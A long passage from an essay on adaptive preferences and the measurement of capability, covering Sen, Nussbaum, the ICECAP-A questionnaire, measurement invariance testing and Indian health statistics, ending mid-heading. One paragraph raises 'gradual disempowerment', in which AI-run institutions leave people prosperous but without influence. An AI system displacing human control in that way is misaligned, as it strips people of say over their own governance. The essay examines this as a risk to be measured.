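When people adapt, their satisfaction can stay the same or even rise as they move to a life they rank lower. Fleurbaey and colleagues compare a graduate in Iceland, who has a life expectancy of 81.5 years and an income of 36,510 dollars, with someone in Sierra Leone who never went to school and has a life expectancy of 41.8 years and an income of 806 dollars. Suppose both have adapted and are equally satisfied. Both may still prefer the Icelandic life, in which case treating them as equally well off would override their preferences. Fleurbaey and colleagues therefore recommend that economists use people's rankings of lives and ignore their satisfaction levels.

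This deals well with faded feelings and recalibrated scales. Changed preferences are harder to deal with. Suppose the old man now prefers an evening with the radio to an afternoon in the garden, and would not go back. His R has changed along with his life, so a method that respects R registers no loss. A measure of capability still registers one, because he can no longer garden. Which is right depends on whether an ability is still worth something to a person who no longer wants it, and measurement cannot settle that.

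The philosopher H. E. Baber has tried to explain why capability might matter to welfare without giving up the idea that only preferences matter. Baber reconstructs Sen's approach so that welfare depends on possible preferences as well as actual ones. A situation is good for someone to the extent that it satisfies preferences they have or could easily have had, and to the extent that it is "fruitful", meaning that it leaves open other situations that would satisfy more of these preferences. The old man could easily have gone on wanting to garden, or wanted to see his brother every week. Because his present situation would frustrate many such preferences, he is worse off than when he could drive, even though it suits the preferences he has now. On this account, capability has value because people might have wanted, and may yet want, other things, so there is no need for a list of what is objectively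 good.

It is hard to say which preferences a person could *easily* have had. Someone who ran the village hall for twenty years could easily want to run it, but a grandchild who has never seen a villager run anything may not easily form that wish. If a decline lasts for generations, the range of preferences people could easily have had may therefore shrink along with their options. On Baber's account, the loss would then appear smaller over time, much as it does in satisfaction reports.

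### Disability

Many disabled people who are content with their lives reject the suggestion that they have merely adapted. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that being disabled does not in itself make a person worse off, objects that the suggestion begs the question. An observer already convinced that disability is a misfortune will take an unhappy disabled person as confirmation and a happy one as a case of adaptation, so nothing a disabled person could say would count as evidence against that view.

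Defenders of capability can accept this, because their measure does not require them to explain anybody's contentment away. Facts about hips, bicycles and the price of tricycles establish that Ben has fewer options, and he may still be perfectly happy. Sen's early work on capability contains an argument that disabled people might welcome. In Basu and López-Calva's retelling, a disabled man is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition, and gets little extra pleasure from an extra dollar. A government that tried to maximise happiness, or to help the least happy, would give him nothing towards the cost of his disability. If it looked at what he is able to do, he would have a claim to help even though he is happy.

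Whether someone lacks a capability also depends on how broadly it is described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends general terms, such as being mobile. A wheelchair user may be as mobile as most people if her town has ramps and accessible buses, and if she is less mobile, the buses may be the cause. If the capability is described as being able to walk, she lacks it however good the buses are. Nussbaum's list, discussed below, includes being able to use the senses, which seems to make deafness a loss even in a community where everybody signs. Either description fits Sen's notation, so somebody has to decide which one identifies a serious loss. Disabled people have relevant knowledge that others lack, which is a good reason to give them a large part in the decision.

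### Whether capability adapts too

The third premise is that capability depends on facts, including facts about customs, and not on attitudes. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, while a labourer in the Europe of his own day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. As standards rise, people need more goods to appear in public without shame. Sen concludes that poverty can be relative in terms of income and absolute in terms of capability. Rising standards complicate satisfaction data because they change how people answer, but a measure of capability should reflect them because they also change what people can do with a given income.

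People's beliefs about their options are more troublesome. Robeyns points out on LibreTexts that a person may have an option but believe that it is closed to her or not for people like her. She cites Tania Burchardt's work on a group of Britons born in 1970, which found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education did so. A researcher might treat a teenager's low expectations as a personal conversion factor, like a bad hip, so that they reduce her measured capability and the measure reflects the effect of deprivation. If the researcher counts only outward obstacles, deprived and privileged teenagers count as having equal capability, and the difference between them looks like free choice.

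A capability measure can also miss a loss when adaptation leads people to pass up options that remain open. Researchers can guard against this by recording what people do as well as what they could do. If fewer and fewer people use an option that is still open, the decline is at least worth investigating. But unchosen options are harder to observe than chosen ones, and researchers often have to ask people about them, which brings back some of the problems of self-report.

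### Which capabilities, and whose values

The argument's conclusion holds only for capabilities that somebody has decided to measure. People can do countless things, some trivial and some bad (the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the abilities to pollute and to kill). A researcher therefore has to choose which capabilities to measure, using values that may themselves have adapted. If the researcher consults the people concerned, a group that has learnt to expect little may leave out the things it has given up hoping for.

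Nussbaum answers with a fixed list of ten central capabilities:

- living a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes moving about freely and being safe from assault
- using the senses, imagination and thought
- having emotional attachments
- practical reason, or forming a view of the good life and planning one's own
- affiliation with other people, on terms of respect
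- living in relation to animals and nature
- play
- control over one's environment, both political and material

Nussbaum holds that a decent political order must bring everybody up to a threshold level of each capability on her list. In her discussion of Sen's work, she defends entitlements that are partly independent of people's preferences, because unjust conditions have often shaped those preferences. According to the abstract of *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), people throughout history have often wanted to deny women much of what is on the list.

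Nussbaum describes village women who had put up with bad conditions without protest until a consciousness-raising programme reached them. Afterwards they were far more discontented, and they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. A satisfaction survey would have recorded the programme as a harm. Nussbaum thinks the women's earlier acceptance reflected a distorted preference, which the programme challenged. Baber thinks they would have chosen clean water all along if they had known they could get it, so they needed information. Both think the women's earlier contentment was a poor guide to policy, but Baber's explanation doesn't assume that anything was wrong with their values.

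Sen declines to draw up such a list. Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, notes that he uses neither a threshold nor a specific set of capabilities. Sen explains that he doesn't object to lists, and finds Nussbaum's very useful for defining minimal rights, but that the right list depends on its purpose. Leaving a capability off a final list gives it zero weight for every purpose, permanently. When India became independent in 1947, it made sense to concentrate on basic health and elementary education and not worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Internet access later became an important capability. Sen wants people to choose capabilities through public reasoning, because open argument can improve their values as well as count them. He credits feminist economists, for example, with showing the importance of freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier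 lists had neglected.

When a whole public has adapted, Sen's safeguard, borrowed from Adam Smith, is that people should try to see their own practices from a certain distance, as others would. Foreigners and domestic dissidents can provide that distance. This works well against a local blind spot, such as one country's acceptance of cruel punishments. It works less well against a slow decline that affects every country, because there would be no unaffected country to observe it. The nearest substitute would be the recorded opinions of people who lived before the decline.

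Nussbaum's method has an advantage on this point, because drawing up a list early protects it from later changes in what everybody expects. Her list is also less rigid than the "cemented" one Sen attacks, since she has never claimed it is final. A workable compromise would be to write the list down at the start, add to it freely, and remove an item only after a public argument about why it no longer matters.

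Weights raise the same problem, although a researcher can often do without exact ones. For each of Ben's options in the bicycle example, Ann has one that is at least as good on both counts, so she has the greater capability whatever weights one gives to distance and shopping. When gains and losses are mixed, Sen suggests agreeing on a range. Suppose that over ten years people's material comfort rises by 6 points and their influence over public decisions falls by 10, each on a scale of 0 to 100. If influence has weight w and comfort has the rest, the overall change is

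6(1 − w) − 10w = 6 − 16w

This is a decline whenever w, the weight on influence, is greater than 0.375. People who disagree about whether that weight should be 0.4 or 0.7 can still agree that things have got worse. If some of them would go as low as 0.2, the two situations remain unranked, which Sen does not consider a serious problem (he sees "no great failure in the inability to babble").

### Paternalism

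The economist Richard Layard, a leading defender of happiness as the goal of policy, warns against second-guessing contented people. He writes that if we accept the idea of false consciousness, "we play God and decide what is good for others" (quoted in Fleurbaey and colleagues).

Part of the reply to the charge of paternalism is that the capability approach leaves people free to choose. A government can make sure everyone is able to eat well and still accept that some people fast. A researcher can record that the old man can no longer drive without implying that he should want a car or that anyone should press one on him. Sen adds that it is paternalistic to reject a person's own evaluation of their life, but not to reject their happiness as the measure of it. A researcher therefore does not disrespect a contented woman by recording that she lacks something she still values.

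This reply no longer works when someone says, on reflection, that she does not value the missing thing at all. Khader's answer, as Robeyns describes it on LibreTexts, is a procedure for people such as development workers. A worker who suspects that a group's preferences are adaptive must first find out, by talking with the group, how those preferences affect its members' basic flourishing. The suspicion may be mistaken, but if good grounds for it remain, the worker and the group look together for a way to change things. Ina Conradie took a similar approach with women in a South African township.

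Khader's procedure is fairly well defended against the charge of playing God, because the people concerned take part in the diagnosis and help decide on the remedy. But it requires conversations that nobody can hold with every respondent in a national survey. Robeyns suggests that analysts of large datasets check whether aspirations differ systematically by class, caste or gender. This can reveal adaptation in a group, but analysts cannot always remove its effects from the data.

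### What remains a matter of choice

If people lose an ability on the list, an accurate measure of capability will change however they feel about the loss. The argument from adaptation establishes this, which is enough to justify collecting such measures alongside satisfaction reports. It does not establish that everyone who loses a listed ability is worse off. To claim that, one must reject Sumner's view that people who are well informed and contented may be no worse off, and decide how much an unused option is worth. A statistical office could reasonably publish the decline in people's options and let readers decide both questions.

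Sen also says that capability does not adequately cover one kind of loss. He imagines that Natasha has decided to go out for the evening, and the authorities then order her to go out. She spends the evening as she would have anyway, but they have violated her freedom because the decision was no longer hers. Her control over the decision belongs to what Sen calls the process aspect of freedom, as opposed to the opportunity aspect.

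The distinction matters for the milder form of gradual disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous while their influence dwindles. Institutions run largely by AI might offer people a wide range of pleasant lives, perhaps wider than they have now, even if people's consent had no effect on which lives were available. A measure that covered only private options could rise while people lost influence. Nussbaum's list includes political control over one's environment, but the result would still depend on how researchers measured that control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has the right to vote but no means of reaching a polling station 200 kilometres away, so she has the formal freedom to vote without the capability. A woman who lives next door to the polling station, in a country where elections no longer affect what the government does, can vote but may be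 unable to take part in governing. Counting voting rights or turnout would not reveal whether she can.

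## Asking people about their capabilities

An observer who watched Sen's fasting man and starving woman for a day could not tell which of them had been able to eat. The observer would have to ask them or check whether they had food at home. Most instruments for measuring capability also consist of questions about what people are able to do, and the answers may adapt just as satisfaction reports do.

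### ICECAP-A

The best-developed of these questionnaires is ICECAP-A, which is for adults. A team of British health economists designed it to compare the benefits of health and social care, including benefits other than health. According to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*, they first interviewed 36 people about what mattered in their lives, then another 18 about how to word the questions. The questionnaire covers five attributes, and respondents pick one of four levels for each.

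| Attribute | Ability | Levels, from full to none |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | to feel settled and secure | in all, many, a few or no areas of life |
| Attachment | to have love, friendship and support | a lot, quite a lot, a little, none |
| Autonomy | to be independent | completely, in many things, in a few things, not at all |
| Achievement | to achieve and progress | in all, many, a few or no aspects of life |
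| Enjoyment | to have enjoyment and pleasure | a lot, quite a lot, a little, none |

Each statement begins with "I can" or "I am able to", or with the negative form at the lowest level. The designers left out income and health because they wanted to measure capabilities themselves, not the things that produce them. *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* explains that the measure includes autonomy because people wanted to be their own person and not a liability to others, and stability because they wanted continuity in friends, work and place.

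Five questions with four levels each give 1,024 possible combinations of answers. Researchers convert each combination into a score from 0 (no capability on any attribute) to 1 (full capability on all five), using a set of weights, called a tariff, that comes from the public. Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, surveyed 413 randomly sampled people using best–worst scaling. In this method, people read descriptions of possible lives, each with one level of every attribute, and pick the best and worst feature of each life. The more readily people pick a level as best, the more it adds to the score.

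The weights need not be evenly spaced. *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* gives the four levels of attachment in ICECAP-O, a related questionnaire for people over 65, values of 0.2535, 0.2325, 0.1340 and −0.0128. Dropping from the top level to the next lowers the score by 0.021, while dropping from the third to the bottom lowers it by 0.147, seven times as much. This is sensible, because losing one's last friend is worse than having slightly fewer friends than one would like. But the average score could barely move early in a decline, when many people drop from the top level to the next. Anyone looking for a slow decline should also publish the share of people at each level.

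### OxCAP-MH and household surveys

Judit Simon and colleagues built OxCAP-MH for mental health research. It has 16 items, each rated from 1 to 5, and covers some things that ICECAP-A leaves out, such as suitable accommodation, the likelihood of assault or discrimination, freedom of expression and the ability to influence local decisions. Its first validation, among patients with psychotic illness, found good reliability.

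The item on local decisions is relevant to gradual disempowerment. ICECAP-A has no items about politics, so a loss of influence might not show up in its scores even if nobody had adapted.

OxCAP-MH descends from work by the economist Paul Anand, who noticed that ordinary household surveys already contained questions about capability. Anand, Santos and Smith (2008), in *The measurement of capabilities*, sort such questions into five kinds:

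- questions about outside opportunities, such as whether people have the use of a car or van when they need one
- questions about personal ability
- questions about constraints, such as whether anything prevents people from moving house
- questions about what people do, combined with their reasons for doing it
- questions about experiences that nearly everyone would avoid if they could, such as violent assault

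The questions about reasons would distinguish the fasting man from the starving woman. Researchers don't need to ask for reasons when they ask about assault, because they can safely assume that the victim did not choose it.

Anand and colleagues put questions of these kinds to about 1,000 British adults in 2005 and used a statistical method to group the respondents by their answers. About 8 per cent fell into a group that scored badly on almost everything. All five personality traits they measured helped predict which group a person belonged to. Anand and colleagues could not tell whether agreeable or emotionally stable people really have more opportunities, perhaps because others help them more, or describe the same opportunities more cheerfully.

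### Consistency, income, health and freedom

To detect slow change, a measure must give stable results over short periods. Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014), in *Test–retest reliability of capability measurement in the UK general population*, had British adults complete ICECAP-A twice, two weeks apart, and analysed the 187 who said that neither their health nor their quality of life had changed. Of these, 84 per cent changed at least one of their five answers. Only 38 per cent did so on EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, although a third of the 187 had reported perfect health both times. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between the two total scores was 0.72 for ICECAP-A and 0.83 for EQ-5D. Rohrbach, Dingemans and colleagues (2021), in *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities*, found 0.79 for both questionnaires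 among 208 Dutch adults. These figures are good enough for comparing large groups, because random variation cancels out in an average. Adaptation would not cancel out, since it moves many people's answers in the same direction.

ICECAP-A scores also differ between people roughly as expected. In *An investigation of the construct validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure*, Al-Janabi, Peters and colleagues (2012) interviewed 418 British adults after predicting which characteristics would go with which answers. Of 97 predicted links, 67 appeared. People with higher incomes reported more capability on all five attributes, and people with physical health problems reported less on most of them. Those who said they could often do the things they wanted to do in life averaged 0.90, compared with 0.66 for those who said "not often". The correlation with that question was 0.54 for ICECAP-A, 0.44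 for EQ-5D and 0.30 for a question about happiness, though only the difference between ICECAP-A and happiness was statistically clear. This modestly supports the claim that ICECAP-A measures freedom, but the question about freedom is also a self-report from the same interview, so a person's cheerfulness or resignation could affect both answers.

Al-Janabi and colleagues had also expected capability to be lower in deprived areas. They compared the answers with official neighbourhood indices of barriers to housing, crime, and the quality of housing and surroundings, but found no significant relationship between any of the three and any of the five attributes. They explain this by arguing that an area index is a poor guide to how deprived a particular resident is, which is plausible because a well-off household can live on a poor street. Alternatively, people may judge what they can do by what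 their neighbours can do. The clear link between capability and personal income counts against a strong effect of this kind, but 418 interviews are too few to rule out a weaker one.

Rencz, Mitev and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement properties of the ICECAP-A capability well-being instrument among dermatological patients*, surveyed 618 people with skin conditions in Hungary. Average ICECAP-A scores rose from 0.62 in the poorest income group to 0.78 in the richest, as they should. But the scores correlated more strongly with life satisfaction (0.69) than with people's ratings of their general health (0.45). This is another reason to doubt that ICECAP-A is independent of how people evaluate their lives. It does not show that capability and satisfaction adapt alike, since good circumstances could raise both. *Braving the waves*, which used ICECAP-A in seven European countries during the COVID-19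 pandemic, classes capability well-being among subjective measures.

### What people take the questions to mean

For *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013) asked 34 British adults to think aloud as they filled in the ICECAP-A questionnaire. The participants made an error or struggled on 16 of 170 answers. Several drew Sen's distinction between what a person can have and what she has. One said that she could have a lot of love and friendship but was "a bit picky and choosy" about company. Others were puzzled by the word "can". One man wondered whether it meant that he was worthy of love, then gave up and answered according to how much love he had.

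People also disagreed about which constraints counted. Some treated a marriage as a limit on their independence, while others saw it as something they had chosen and could in principle leave. Some thought about the present, while others thought about their potential, and thinking about potential made their capabilities seem larger.

Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, compared what people said they were able to do (capability) with what they said they actually did (functioning). For each attribute, 943 relatives of meningitis patients reported both. The two answers were the same in 86 per cent of cases, capability was higher in 12 per cent, and functioning was higher in the remaining 2 per cent. About a third of respondents reported unused capability on at least one attribute, most often achievement.

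People in poor health reported unused capability more often than healthy people did. Illness seems unlikely to give people more options to turn down. Al-Janabi suggests that people in poor health remember what they used to do and regard it as something they can still do. If so, answers to capability questions can hide a loss even when people haven't lowered their standards. For example, a woman whose hip has failed may report that she "can" be independent because she always was.

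In think-aloud interviews, Al-Janabi and colleagues found two kinds of adaptation. In one, older people reinterpreted "achievement" to mean keeping healthy or pursuing a hobby, rather than having a career and a family. The interviewers thought this fairly harmless, since an older person's idea of achievement is no less valid than a younger person's. It would be more worrying if paid work disappeared for everyone and people began to count only what was left. Their answers might stay high, and we couldn't tell from them whether the new achievements were as good as the old.

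The other kind, in which the standard itself drops, appeared on the health questionnaire. A 77-year-old man who had to sit down for five minutes in every half hour reported no problems with walking because he was doing well for his age. The interviewers found no such drop on ICECAP-A, but they spoke to 34 people, few of them seriously ill, and could easily have missed it.

### Measurement invariance

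Statisticians have a way of checking whether different groups use a questionnaire in the same manner, called measurement invariance testing. It starts from the assumption that a person's answers to several questions all reflect one underlying quantity, in this case capability, which nobody can observe directly. If K is a person's capability, their expected answer to question i is

answerᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢK

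Here aᵢ sets the general level of answers to that question and bᵢ is how strongly they respond to capability. The researcher estimates this model in, say, a healthy group and an ill group, then makes the groups share more and more of it:

1. **Same structure** (configural invariance). The same questions hang together in both groups.
2. **Same sensitivity** (metric invariance). Each bᵢ is equal in both groups, so an extra unit of capability moves the answer equally far.
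3. **Same level** (scalar invariance). Each aᵢ is also equal, so a healthy person and an ill person with the same capability give the same answer on average.
4. **Same scatter** (residual invariance). Answers also vary around the expected value by the same amount.

After each step, the researcher checks whether the model fits the answers noticeably worse. A common measure is the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit, and a drop of more than about 0.01 counts as failure. If the questionnaire passes the third step, researchers usually accept comparisons of the groups' averages.

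In *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences*, Ubels and Schlander (2023) applied the test to 8,022 people in six countries, including healthy people and people with conditions such as arthritis, cancer or depression. Everyone except the Norwegians received ICECAP-A, a total of 6,845 people, and 6,756 of these belonged to health groups large enough to compare. Across the health groups, the fit index fell from 0.994 to 0.991 with equal sensitivities, to 0.983 with equal levels and to 0.957 with equal scatter, so ICECAP-A passed the first three steps and failed the last. On this evidence, the average scores of healthy people (0.89), people with arthritis (0.81) and people with depression (0.63) can be compared with one another. ICECAP-A passed all four steps across groups that differed in age, sex or education. WeRFree, a questionnaire designed by Ubels and Schlander, only just passed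 the third step across health groups.

Rencz and colleagues had earlier found more problems among their Hungarian patients. ICECAP-A passed the first three steps when they compared men with women, people with different levels of income and education, and people in good and poor general health. It failed the third step when they compared people over and under 65, people with and without partners, and people whose skin disease severely affected their lives with those whose disease did not. The last failure is the most relevant to adaptation, but the severe group had only 66 patients. A failure also does not show that anyone has adapted, since groups can interpret a question differently for many reasons.

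### A shift the test cannot detect

Passing the test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that every question is equally sensitive to capability, and that ill people really have less capability than healthy people, so their answers should be one level lower on every question. The table gives invented averages for this case, with levels numbered from 1 to 4.

| | Healthy | Ill, not adapted | Ill, all answers adapted | Ill, only autonomy adapted |
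|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Attachment | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Autonomy | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Achievement | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Enjoyment | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Average gap from healthy | – | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If ill people have lowered their standards only for autonomy, they fall short of healthy people by half a level there and by a full level everywhere else. No single difference in capability can explain that pattern, so the test should fail in a large enough sample. If they have lowered their standards for everything, they fall short by half a level on all five questions. The model explains this perfectly well by concluding that they have lost half as much capability as they really have. With every bᵢ equal to 1, the algebra shows why:

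aᵢ + K + 0.5 = aᵢ + (K + 0.5)

The left side describes a person with capability K who has raised every answer by half a level, and the right side describes a person who has not adapted and has half a unit more capability. Their answers are identical, so no analysis of the answers alone can tell them apart. The test would miss the adaptation that hides half of the loss, even though it would detect the one that hides a tenth.

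In real questionnaires, some questions are more sensitive than others, so an equal shift on all of them would not be completely hidden. For that, the more sensitive questions would have to shift more. But the test tolerates small misfits, so it could still miss a moderate shift.

Ubels and Schlander acknowledge that passing the test is not evidence against adapted preferences, and that a general difference in how groups respond is hard to detect this way. How likely such a difference is depends on how people adapt. The test might catch the reinterpretation of "achievement", which concerned one question, but a general lowering of expectations would be harder to detect. The ICECAP-A levels also share a few words, so if people came to mean less by "a lot", their answers on attachment and enjoyment would rise together.

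The method also needs a reference group that has not adapted. Ubels and Schlander suggest using reasonably healthy members of the public for now. That works for illness, but not for a decline that affects everyone. Researchers could compare against answers from twenty years earlier, but the test would not detect an equal shift over time, just as it does not detect an equal shift between groups. Anchoring vignettes could in principle reveal such a shift, if their own assumptions held.

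### Patients near the end of life

Listening to people think aloud as they answer a questionnaire can reveal whom they are comparing themselves with, which statistics cannot. For *Adaptation, acceptance and adaptive preferences in health and capability well-being measurement*, Coast, Bailey and colleagues (2018) held think-aloud interviews with 33 hospice patients, 22 people close to them and 17 health professionals. The questionnaires included ICECAP-A, EQ-5D and a capability measure for the end of life. The patients had adapted their lives to their symptoms, and many saw accepting their condition as a positive choice, but most were well aware of what they had lost. With some exceptions, they rated their health and capability by comparison with healthy, capable people, and did not show adaptive preferences.

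This is the best evidence that people can still report a lost capability after adapting to the loss. It fits Sen's point that someone can be reconciled to a loss and still recognise it as one. But terminal illness is an unusually visible loss, and a hospice patient can remember being well and sees healthy visitors every day. Someone whose options had shrunk a little each year, along with everybody else's, would have fewer such reminders. Researchers discovered that satisfaction reports adapt by following people from before a loss until years after it, and none of these studies did that.

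### Wording

Some wordings leave much more room for adaptation than others.

| Statement | What the respondent has to judge |
|---|---|
| "I can have all of the love and friendship that I want" | how much they want |
| "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" | how much counts as a lot |
| "I have no problems in walking about" | what counts as a problem, perhaps for someone of their age |
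| "I have the use of a car when I need one" | whether a car is available, and when they need it |
| "I can walk a kilometre" | whether they could do it |

The statement about wanting comes from ICECAP-O, and a person's answer to it can rise because they have come to want less. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* notes that isolated people can come to feel no need for more company. Such a person could truthfully choose the top level. *Comparing the measurement properties of the ICECAP-A and ICECAP-O instruments* reports that Hungarians aged 50 to 70 who completed both questionnaires scored slightly higher on ICECAP-O (0.87) than on ICECAP-A (0.85). Wanting less could explain the difference, but this is weak evidence because the questionnaires also differ in their other attributes and in their tariffs.

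A question about health can be as open to adaptation as one about love. In Anand and colleagues' survey, the group that scored badly on almost everything was also the youngest, with an average age of 38, and more than half of its members reported limited health. Anand and colleagues suspect the wording explains this, because the health question told people to allow for their age. An old man could therefore report good health despite bad knees that would lead a young man to report limited health.

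The man who gave up his garden, his car and his committee might score well on ICECAP-A. He enjoys the radio, so he can have "quite a lot" of pleasure. His neighbour brings the shopping and he makes his own decisions, so he is independent in many things. He might have given the same answers fifteen years earlier. But even if he had grown used to his situation, he would probably no longer agree that he could dig for half an hour, drive to his brother's house or chair a meeting.

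Concrete questions also have a drawback, because each covers so little. Al-Janabi and colleagues expected people to find questions such as "are you able to walk to the shops?" easier to understand, but also saw an advantage in broad ones. People answering about enjoyment or achievement brought in travel, meals out, work and study, and some seemed to think harder about these questions than about those on their health. A list of specific abilities would have to be very long to cover as much, and parts of it would go out of date. For example, being unable to drive would matter much less in a town with plenty of cheap self-driving taxis.

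A survey can include both broad and concrete questions. If the average ICECAP-A score stayed at 0.85 for twenty years while fewer and fewer people said they could walk a kilometre, repair a shelf or get a local decision changed, either those abilities would have stopped mattering or people would have got used to lacking them. Researchers would need the concrete questions to notice the decline, though the broad ones could not show which explanation was right.

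Even "I can walk a kilometre" is partly a guess for someone who has not tried lately. A person who has stopped walking far may say for years that they still can, and the only way to check whether they are right is to watch them walk.

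## Health measured by observation rather than report

A survey team can time people as they walk, take their blood pressure and count the deaths in a district without asking anyone how they feel. These measurements do not change when people get used to being ill. Sen argued against relying on people's own reports of illness by comparing two Indian states.

### Kerala and Bihar

In a 2002 editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, Sen pointed out that Kerala had the highest literacy and longest lives of any Indian state, but by far the highest rate of reported illness. People in Bihar, a poor state with short lives, bad schools and few doctors, reported the least illness. Americans reported higher rates than Keralites, disease by disease. Sen thought that people with schooling and nearby doctors are better at recognising treatable conditions, while others may see the same complaints as a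 natural part of life.

In the mid-1990s, life expectancy was about 73 years in Kerala and 60 in Bihar. Yet 112 of every 1,000 Keralites reported being ill, compared with 56 in India as a whole, according to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants*. Bihar has since closed much of the gap in life expectancy, but the gap in reported illness remains. In 2025, 39.7 per cent of Keralites reported an ailment in the previous 15 days, compared with 9.9 per cent of Biharis, according to Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*. Kerala still has India's highest life expectancy, at 75.1 years compared with 70.3 nationally, the Deccan Herald reported.

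Age cannot explain the whole difference, although Kerala has an older population and old people are ill more often. The National Statistics Office's *Press Note on Survey on Household Social Consumption* (2026) gives national rates of reported ailments of 43.9 per cent for people aged 60 and over and 22.5 per cent for those aged 45 to 59. If a quarter of Keralites were 60 or over, which is more than the true share, and all the rest were between 45 and 59, about 28 per cent would report an ailment at the national rates (0.25 × 43.9 + 0.75 × 22.5), compared with the actual figure of almost 40 per cent.

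More diagnosis is another possible explanation. Dilip (2002), in *Understanding levels of morbidity and hospitalization in Kerala, India*, compared rich and poor Keralites in 1995–96. The richest and poorest quarters reported acute ailments equally often, at 76 per 1,000 people, but the richest reported more than twice as many chronic ones, 59 against 25. Anyone can tell that they have a fever, whereas high blood pressure often goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it. (Dilip adds that the way richer people live may give them more chronic disease.)

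Good care can also raise the number of sick people by keeping them alive. If 10 people in every 1,000 develop diabetes each year and live with it for ten years, about 100 in 1,000 have it at any time. If better treatment lets them live with it for twenty years, the number rises to 200, even though people fall ill no more often. Dilip found in *Age-Specific Analysis of Reported Morbidity in Kerala, India* that Keralites report living with disease for longer than other Indians.

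The evidence for Sen's explanation is mixed. If schooling makes people notice illness, educated Indians should report more of it, but *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian and colleagues, 2009) found that Indians with no schooling reported the most. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) found the same pattern in a survey of 333,104 people. These findings count against the idea that uneducated people fail to notice when they are ill. They count less against the idea that where people live affects whether they notice, since an unschooled woman in Kerala has hospitals nearby and neighbours who use them. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (Chen and Mahal, 2010) compared older people's ratings of their own health with their hospital stays, chronic diseases and disabilities. It found that where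 women lived affected how they rated a given state of health, while schooling made little difference within a region.

Blood pressure readings allow a more direct check. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) uses a 2010 survey of four states in which interviewers asked people over 45 about high blood pressure and also measured it. In Rajasthan, 3 per cent reported a diagnosis from a health professional, but 47 per cent had high readings. In Kerala both figures were 33 per cent. Self-reports therefore made the condition appear eleven times as common in Kerala as in Rajasthan, when it was actually less common. Kerala's figures matched partly by chance, because 57 per cent of people with high readings had said they did not have the condition, while 28 per cent of those with normal readings had said they did. Some of the latter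 were presumably taking effective medication, so a normal reading does not always mean that a person is free of the condition.

The survey did not cover Bihar until 2017–18. *Diagnosis and Treatment of Hypertension Among People Aged 45 Years and Over* counts people as hypertensive if they reported a diagnosis or had a high reading. By this measure, 60.3 per cent of older Keralites and 42.1 per cent of older Biharis had hypertension. Among those with the condition, about 68 per cent of Keralites and 59.5 per cent of Biharis already knew they had it. If Biharis with hypertension had been as likely to know as their Keralite counterparts, 28.6 per cent of older Biharis would have reported it instead of 25.1 per cent, still far below Kerala's 41.0 per cent. Most of the difference in reports therefore reflects a real difference in blood pressure, some of which is due to age.

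Sen was right that Bihar's low rates of reported illness are no sign of good health. IHME, a health statistics institute in Seattle, estimated with Indian partners that the burden of disease and early death per person in 2016 was lowest in Kerala and Goa. But at least for high blood pressure, Keralites report more illness partly because they have more of it, not only because they are more likely to notice it.

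India now faces the same puzzle over time. Reported illness rose from 7.5 per cent in 2017–18 to 13.1 per cent in 2025, and the National Statistics Office presented the rise as an improvement in early detection. That may be correct, but if more reported illness can reflect better detection, some other measure is needed to tell whether health has worsened.

### Deaths and their causes

Deaths are much harder to reinterpret than self-reported health, and most countries have counted them for a long time. But death counts leave out conditions that make life worse without ending it, such as arthritis, blindness and most depression.

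In *Rising morbidity and mortality in midlife among white non-Hispanic Americans in the 21st century* (2015), the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton showed that the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 rose between 1999 and 2013, while it kept falling in other rich countries. Drug and alcohol poisoning, suicide and liver disease accounted for most of the increase, which was steepest among people with the least education. Case and Deaton later called these "deaths of despair" and attributed them to the long decline of secure, respected work for people without degrees. If they are right, such deaths are valuable evidence when satisfaction reports may reflect adaptation, because people who drink themselves to death have not adapted to their circumstances.

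Others dispute both the size of the increase and its cause. Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach found that the average age within the 45–54 group had risen as the baby boomers passed through it. Correcting for this removed much of the increase, but not the contrast with other countries. Christopher Ruhm estimated that worsening local economies explained less than a tenth of the rise in drug deaths, and put more weight on drugs becoming easier to get and more dangerous. Recent figures partly support him. American overdose deaths fell from about 110,000 in 2023 to about 80,000 in 2024, and changes in the drug supply and wider use of naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, are more likely reasons than a similar fall in despair within a year.

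Suicide statistics also depend on someone deciding what each person died of. India's National Crime Records Bureau recorded about 28 suicides per 100,000 people in Kerala in 2022 and fewer than one in Bihar. Kerala may well have the higher rate, but Bihar's would be among the lowest in the world, which suggests that some suicides there go unrecorded. Families often have reasons to tell the police that a death was an accident. Suicide is also rare, killing about one American in 7,000 each year, so even where the records are good, life could get somewhat worse for millions of people without any visible change in the rate.

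### Strength, walking speed and memory

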